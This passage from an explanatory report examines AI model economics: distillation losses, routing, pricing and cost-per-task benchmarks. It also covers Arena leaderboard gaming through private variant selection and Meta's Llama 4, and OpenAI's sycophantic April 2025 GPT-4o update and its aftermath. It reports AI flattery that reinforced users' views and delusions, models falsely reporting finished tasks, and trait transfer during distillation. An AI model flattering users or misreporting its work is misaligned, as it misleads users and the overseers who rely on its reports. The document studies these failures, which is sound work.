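loss = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. Suppose the next word could be "cheap", "inexpensive" or "costly". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. It reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

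A rival that sees only the teacher's finished text can still train on it, but learns less from each word. It sees that the teacher wrote "cheap", but not that "inexpensive" was the next most likely choice. Either way, the student may pick up quirks along with skills. In one case, a student trained on lists of numbers generated by its teacher picked up the teacher's preference for a particular animal.

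A student model has less capacity than its teacher, so it can't match the teacher on everything. Training lowers the average loss, and rare requests barely affect that average. Suppose one token in a thousand comes from questions about obscure tax rules. If the student gets much worse at these and their loss rises by 2, the average rises by only 0.002. If the capacity this frees lowers the loss on everything else by 0.01, the average falls overall. Training will therefore push the student towards this change, even though a customer who asks about an obscure tax rule once a year might not want it.

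### What smaller models keep and lose

DeepSeek measured the losses when it distilled R1, its large reasoning model, into several smaller ones. It reported these scores, in percent, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The students were Qwen models with 32 billion and 7 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for R1:

| Test | R1 | 32-billion student | 7-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 92.8 |
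| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 55.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 62.1 | 49.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 37.6 |

The 7-billion-parameter student model kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 57 percent on the programming test. A buyer who compared the two models only on school mathematics would see almost no difference and would miss the large gap in programming.

Measurements from 2026 show a similar gap between cheap and expensive models, though developers seldom disclose which cheap models they distilled. On the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 in June and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, both models ran at maximum effort, and Opus 5 scored 51 while Luna, the model that had matched o3 on GPQA Diamond so cheaply, scored 37. At low effort, a task cost $1.10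 on Opus 5 and $0.01 on Luna.

Private tests may reveal losses that public ones miss. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60 percent of it came from tests with private questions or answers, and the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. One explanation is that open-weight models had benefited more from questions that had leaked into training data. But the new index also has different and probably harder tasks, including one based on whether the maintainer of a software project would accept a model's change, and cheap models could do worse on those even if no questions had leaked.

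### Routing easy requests to cheap models

A company can use both a cheap model and a good one, with a router picking between them for each request. Some routers predict how hard a request will be and send it to the cheapest model likely to handle it. Others try the cheap model first, check its answer, and pass the request to a better model if the answer looks poor. Databricks sells a predictive router for programmers, which its *AI governance with Unity Gateway* describes as choosing both the model and its harness for each coding task.

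If a cheap model costs $0.05 per task and an expensive one costs $1.62, a router that sends 70 percent of tasks to the cheap one lowers the average cost to 0.7 × $0.05 + 0.3 × $1.62 = $0.52. Nearly all of that comes from the expensive model, so the savings depend mostly on how many tasks the router can send to the cheap one.

This is also why a model's volume and revenue can diverge so much. The same customer may send thousands of simple requests to V4 Flash and a few difficult ones to Opus. Customers then select among models within each tier, so V4 Flash competes with Gemini Flash, and Opus competes with the best GPT models.

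A router can save money safely only if it can identify easy requests, and some difficult requests look easy. A request to change a date in a contract may be trivial, or the change may affect six other clauses. In the second case, a cheap model will probably change only the date and report success. A router that checks answers before passing them on can catch obvious failures, but this one would look correct.

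### Does a lower price bring more use?

Aubakirova and colleagues compared the price and total use of models on OpenRouter and found that a model that cost 10 percent less tended to have only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. They take this as a sign that demand is relatively insensitive to price.

The same data give good reason for doubt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens, 38 times as much as Qwen 2 7B at $0.05, and had about 9,000 times as much use. Claude was a much better model, so the comparison doesn't show that Qwen's developer could win users by raising its price.

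A comparison across models at one time mixes the effect of price with the effect of everything that comes with a higher price:

slope across models = effect of price + effect of the quality that comes with price

Suppose that among equally good models, a 1 percent higher price reduces use by 1 percent. But models that cost 1 percent more are usually better, and suppose the extra quality raises use by 0.94 percent. The slope across models is then −1 + 0.94 = −0.06, which is within the range that Aubakirova and colleagues found, even though buyers in this example care a lot about price.

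Demand can also affect price, because developers set prices partly according to demand. A developer has little reason to cut the price of a popular model and may give away one that nobody wants. Aubakirova and colleagues don't formally analyse causality. A better test would cut one model's price for a random half of its customers and compare how much each half used it.

Without such an experiment, changes over time are the next best evidence, and they suggest that many buyers respond to price. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 at a higher price than its predecessor. By the end of the month, it had only 7 percent of the Flash family's tokens, while version 3.0 had 90 percent. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro had quickly reached 30 percent of its own family's tokens. Quality and timing may also have differed, but the slow start of the more expensive Flash model is what one would expect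 if customers cared about price.

In July, the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6 percent. If customers had kept June's mix of models, it would have stayed about the same. In the terms of Price's equation, nearly all of the fall was selection rather than transmission. But some of the fall came from additional simple work, not from customers replacing expensive models. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42 percent, mainly because 85 percent of its added volume went to GPT-5-Nano.

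The price American companies actually pay per million tokens has also fallen, from $1.15 in March to $0.68, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform (Fortune, 2026). The share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September.

### Equal scores at very different costs

Price per token can mislead buyers. Gaba and colleagues tested models on real changes to Databricks' code and found that Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet cost $2.09 per task and completed 81 percent of the tasks, while Opus cost $1.94 and completed 87 percent. Dividing cost by success rate gives $2.58 per completed task for Sonnet and $2.23 for Opus. GLM 5.2 was statistically tied with Opus on quality and cost $1.28 per task. Databricks then made GLM 5.2 its default model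 for coding, according to The Decoder.

The harness around the model matters about as much. Opus 4.8 cost 2.08 times as much to run in Claude Code as in a simple harness called Pi, mainly because Pi sent the model about a third as much text at each turn. The model passed a similar share of tasks in both, 85 percent in one and 87 percent in the other.

By November, the differences were much larger. Le Fil IA gives these figures from Databricks' coding benchmark:

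| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 89% | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | $1.62 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 95% | $1.53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96% | $7.47 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had a low price per token but needed an average of 140 turns per task, and cost $11.97.

This score and this cost don't fully explain which models Databricks' customers use. In early November Opus 5.5 had 38 percent of the tokens that those customers used on proprietary models, although Luna matched its score for a thirty-second of the price and Muse Wonder beat it for slightly less. Some customers may not have known about the alternatives or had time to switch. Others may have noticed something that the benchmark doesn't measure. The benchmark consists of self-contained changes with good automated tests. A model passes if its code passes the tests, even if the next programmer would find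 that code hard to understand.

### When cheapness means efficiency

A buyer gains from a cheaper model if the saving exceeds the cost of any extra mistakes. But the buyer can act only on the mistakes that come to light. Let S be the saving per task, L the expected cost of the extra mistakes, and v the share of that cost that the buyer notices and traces to the model before choosing again. A buyer who wants to save money will switch when S is greater than vL, and is better off only when S is greater than L. Price therefore selects for efficiency when S > L, and for unseen loss of quality when

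vL < S < L

Moving from Opus 5.5 to Luna saves $1.57 per task. Suppose Luna's code has an extra 1 percent chance of containing a fault that costs $500 to fix, so the expected damage per task, L, is $5. A buyer who traces half of these faults to Luna counts $2.50 of that damage and stays with Opus. A buyer who traces a fifth counts $1, switches to Luna, and loses $3.43 per task overall. Buyers switch whenever v, the share of faults they trace to Luna, is below 31 percent.

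For much of the work that DeepSeek won, L is probably small. If a personal assistant suggests a dull birthday present, it does little harm, and the user notices anyway. For such work, price competition is good for buyers and pushes developers to get the same result from fewer and cheaper tokens. The same is true of coding with thorough tests, for whatever the tests cover.

Choosing a model by price is more dangerous when mistakes are expensive and hard to notice, as in the simulated market that charged for tokens and never checked the sums. Buyers of back-office work may protect themselves by paying for a model with a good reputation, but this helps only if the reputation is based on checked results. Delay makes such a reputation harder to build, because a fault that appears nine months later counts towards v only if the buyer remembers which model wrote the code. In July alone, three in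 five of Vercel's larger teams changed at least a quarter of their model mix.

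## Llama 4 and the leaderboard based on users' votes

A buyer who can't test every new model may rely on a public ranking. The best known is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena, and in 2025 it was called LMArena. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a paper based on these votes, describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so, as the paper points out, a famous brand gives a model no advantage.

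### From votes to ratings

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. Each AI model i has a strength πᵢ, and its chance of beating model j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Arena publishes them on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a rating of R stands for a strength proportional to 10^(R/400). The formula then becomes

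P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

In the week to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Ignoring ties, that 24-point lead gave Gemini a 53 percent chance of winning a vote between the two (1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400))). A 100-point lead would raise it to 64 percent.

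### Two versions of Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released an open-weight model called Llama 4 Maverick. The announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (Elo is the chess rating system). That score ranked second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the programmer Simon Willison at first took this for the released model's rank, then added a correction when he noticed the wording.

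Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that this version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The public version was more concise. When Arena ranked the public version too, it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who had to scroll down to 32nd place to find it.

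*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with all kinds of versions and had optimised this one for chat. Despite its headline, the article notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid custom versions and that the entry's full name included "Experimental". Arena replied that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference.

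Anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its rank got a model without some of the traits that had won the votes. In terms of the breeder's equation, heritability was low, because the released model kept little of the advantage that voters had selected for.

### The best of 27 variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before it launched Llama 4. The study found that developers could enter many variants under anonymous labels and publish only the best score. Google had ten private variants in the first three months of 2025, while the startup Reka had one and academic laboratories had none. The researchers examined records of two million contests and 243 models. Several of them work for Cohere, a developer whose own models are on the leaderboard.

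Picking the best of many scores raises a rating even if all the variants are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. In an even contest, the win rate over n votes has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.5/√n, or 0.0091 for 3,000 votes. Near 50 percent, each rating point changes the win rate by about 0.00144, so the standard error of the rating is 0.0091 / 0.00144, or about 6.3 points.

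Any one variant has only a 2.3 percent chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true rating. But the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or 46 percent. On average, the best of 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors too high:

| Equally good variants | Average lift of the best, in standard errors | In points, at 1,000 votes each | In points, at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
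| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

A gain of 13 points raises a model's share of votes against an equally rated opponent from 50 percent to only 52 percent. In the standings of late November 2026, though, the same gain would have moved the tenth-placed model up to third.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but the noise was enough to put four other models between the two copies.

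Arena also objected to a simulation in the paper that showed gains of 100 points or more, because the result depended on how much variation Singh and colleagues had assumed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table. The paper's text now gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summaries still gives about 100 points for ten.

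Gains that large require variants that really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, argues that such differences are no problem, because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 15 points and luck adds a standard error of 6.3. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 6.3²) = 16.3, and the best one is about 33 points above the average. Real differences account for 15²/16.3² = 0.85 of the variance, a share analogous to heritability. About 28 of the 33 points would therefore remain when new voters judged the model.

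Luck is probably the smaller part of what a developer gains by testing many variants. But the lasting 28 points mean only that voters keep preferring the variant, which benefits buyers only if they share the voters' preferences.

### Data from the voters

Private testing also gives developers data on what voters ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of contests, while Reka's highest share was 3.3 percent.

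Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. Cohere itself had tested nine that year, more than OpenAI or xAI. These replies answer the charge of favouritism better than they answer the complaint about data, because a large developer with many strong models still gets far more data.

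To find out what the data are worth, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on three mixtures of examples. They then compared it with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
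|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

An increase in win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent against the same opponent is equivalent to about 200 rating points, far more than luck could add. The model's general knowledge did not improve. Arena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard. The gain may indeed be a different size there. Some of it may also come from training on real conversations of any kind, which would make the model more useful outside Arena too.

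Developers can predict some of the prompts their models will receive from Arena next month, because some prompts repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

### New rules

Arena has since changed its rules. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard at launch, before the model is available elsewhere, must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until voters can judge it again. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from contests, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in contests, when only 47 were officially retired.

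Since September 2025, a model that its developer first tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough votes after release. These new votes reduce the effect of early luck on its score. For example, if a model enters the leaderboard with 3,000 votes and a score that is 13 points too high by luck, another 27,000 votes reduce the excess to about 1.3 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* proposed that Arena publish every variant's score and cap the number of variants at, for example, three at a time. These were its two strictest proposals, and Arena adopted neither. Developers can still test many variants, withdraw the ones they don't like and receive the conversations. The new rules deal well with mislabelled entries and fairly well with lucky scores, but a developer can still tune a model to appeal to Arena's voters, as long as it then releases that model.

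### What voters reward

The length of an answer has a strong effect on votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured it by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model. With β as the logarithm of a model's strength, the model for a contest between A and B becomes

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β_A − β_B + γz

where P is the chance that A wins and z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a z of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The same calculation that estimates the strengths also estimates γ, the effect of length on votes. Suppose γ is 0.3. A model whose answers are always twice as long as its rival's then gains 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, or about 17 rating points, and style control removes those points from its rating.

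Li and colleagues also corrected for headers, bold type and lists. Length mattered most, and formatting had a smaller effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

The correction can remove too much. A longer answer may win because it includes a useful explanation, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't distinguish this from a preference for length itself. They planned randomised trials to separate the two. The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary formula for its leaderboard of search tools because style affected those votes differently.

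Arena has found other influences on votes that are unrelated to the quality of the answer. In 2026, it began turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to, even though they couldn't see the names. Arena now corrects for both, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Confidence and agreement are harder to count than headers, and the evidence on them comes from outside Arena. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2024) found that people checking answers for factual errors missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people comparing two answers were more likely to prefer one that matched their views. Arena's voters probably have similar tastes, but many of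 their prompts, such as a request for a program, leave little room for flattery. Developers that collect user feedback inside their own products face the same problem, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

Developers still take Arena seriously. Its text leaderboard gained 13 models in September 2026, including new ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Arena also sells detailed evaluations to developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June these sales were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Because Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, it has a reason to keep them happy, but also a strong reason to protect its reputation.

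Arena's *Product Changelog* describes another service, introduced in July, that ranks models without new votes by using reward models trained on millions of past votes. A developer that selects variants this way relies on a proxy for users' votes, which are themselves a proxy for model quality.

It is less clear how much buyers rely on the leaderboard. No Chinese model was in its top 20 in late November, although DeepSeek alone had handled about a quarter of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July. Price explains much of that difference, but votes and use also differ among Anthropic's models. Vercel's customers had begun to leave Claude Opus 4.6 for its successor in April, yet in late November Opus 4.6 had the same rating as the brand-new Fable 5.2. A week earlier, the newer Opus 4.8 had ranked 27th, according to IT之家. Perhaps most prompts are now too easy to reveal differences between strong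 models, or perhaps Anthropic tuned its later models more for long coding jobs than for conversation.

Scores at the top are also very close. In late November, only two points separated seventh place from tenth. In IT之家's September summary, even a model with more than 27,000 votes had a margin of error of 5 points. A buyer can't learn much from the order of such models, and a developer can gain several places by slightly changing a model's tone.

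Users vote within a session, so their votes reward competence at long tasks only where it shows in the first few answers. Arena has begun to measure longer tasks. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models partly by whether users download the files an agent makes, express disapproval or ask it to try again. In October, Arena added an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task.

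These measures capture more of an agent's work than a vote between two answers does, but they still miss faults that appear after the user leaves. They can also reward the wrong thing. Until the end of September, Agent Arena's "steerability" score counted how well a model fixed mistakes after a user corrected it, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit.

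## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Developers also collect votes inside their own products and can use them both to train the next version of a model and to rank it. OpenAI did both in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The resulting update flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, and in more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

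### A new reward signal

OpenAI had updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times since its launch in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI trains the model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the answers are scored on several reward signals, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

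The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

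0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which is true once w is above one third. If w starts at 0.25, one change that adds 0.05 leaves the honest answer ahead. A second change of the same size brings w to 0.35, and the flattering answer wins.

### Tests that also measured approval

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for the New York Times, that OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving a new version to a small share of users and comparing those users' behaviour with everyone else's. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

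These signals all measured approval at or near the time of use. People press a thumb button or pick one of two answers just after reading. Whether users return daily is measured over a longer period, but someone who comes back for more praise of a business plan still counts as a success, even if the plan fails the next year.

The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to improve. Averages can also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about seven people in a test group of 10,000.

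OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before release, also generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The problem was already well known. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found larger models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

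The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent a long time talking to the model and said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

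### Three days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving acceptably. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

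OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". But that version, a March update called GG, was also rather sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. GG was among "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written were too flattering. The company accepted some flattery and kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The flattery and the skills were correlated traits in the breeder's sense, meaning that selecting for the skills also kept the flattery.

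### Do people prefer a flattering model?

OpenAI has not published its A/B results, but independent experiments suggest the same thing. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models approved far more often than human advisers, who did so 39 percent of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", seems to mean percentage points, since the differences on the three sets of questions were 48, 51 and 47.

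The middle figure comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of them. A model that answered at random would side with the poster about half the time, so we can't tell from this result alone whether the models were flattering people or judging poorly. The advice questions are better evidence because they have a human rate for comparison.

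The experiments on people are more informative. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effects of a sycophantic reply, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality | Likelihood of returning |
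|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Written dilemma, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave better ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after a sycophantic one. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

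The effects were smaller in the live chat, which is closest to ordinary use. The comparison was also stark, because the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Some participants may simply have disliked being scolded. The experiment also recorded what people said they would do, not whether they came back.

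In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabeled, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate survey, people had said they wanted emotional support much more from friends and family than from AI. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) likewise warns that what people say they want from AI may differ from what they prefer when they use it.

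Repeated use doesn't seem to make people tire of flattery, so it may not correct a bad first choice of chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day. Those with the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful throughout and increasingly felt that it understood them. They also ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The effect was small (0.20 standard deviations), and they didn't spend less time with others. But a user would be unlikely to trace such a change to a chatbot, or to press thumbs-down because of it.

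### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Many users hated the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that other users cancelled their subscriptions.

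Altman announced on 10 August that GPT-4o would return. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes him admitting that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 was better in most ways. Paying customers could soon select GPT-4o again, and VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

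Flattery was only part of what users missed about GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13 percent described depending on it for work, with some overlap. Many objected mainly to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

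The protest also influenced GPT-4o's successors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In January, OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and a choice of personalities. OpenAI thus built some of GPT-4o's appeal into the later models. This does not show whether they also kept its flattery, since a model can be warm and still disagree with users.

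OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could still choose it, because it appears to include free users, who could not. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days and was the default for 451 of them. Most ChatGPT users use whatever model OpenAI gives them, and turnover is much slower than on the gateways, where a model's traffic can halve in six weeks.

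### What the lawsuits allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change the product.

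OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, adds that, by the company's figures, teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. But an average is weak evidence of how much the heaviest users use it, and the states' case is largely about people who came to rely on it.

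The states still have to prove their claims, but OpenAI has written that the April update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It has also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations.

The link to serious harm is harder to establish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some might have had a crisis anyway. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, but this may be partly because unhappy people use chatbots more.

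The withdrawn update can't explain all of these cases either. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, before that update existed.

### Did the market correct itself?

The April withdrawal is weak evidence that the market corrects bad products. Customers complained and OpenAI replaced the update within days, but it acted on public ridicule and its own judgement. It has not reported that people used ChatGPT less that weekend, and its A/B test had found that they used the new version more. The subscription cancellations came in August, after OpenAI had taken away the more flattering model.

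Complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o in April and to bring GPT-4o back in August. Each reversal took three days. Public complaints work quickly when people can see or feel what has changed. Users can see that praise for a soggy cereal cafe is flattery, but if ChatGPT wrongly assures them that a quarrel was their sister's fault, they have no reason to complain.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy. That seems right for subtle sycophancy, though blatant flattery evidently damages a developer's reputation somewhat. After April, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. A competitor could do the same before it has a similar failure.

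Courts respond to harms that users' ratings miss, but they are much slower:

| Response | Date | Time since the April update |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI changes the system prompt | 27 April 2025 | 2 days |
| OpenAI starts the rollback | 28 April 2025 | 3 days |
| Adam Raine's parents sue | August 2025 | about 4 months |
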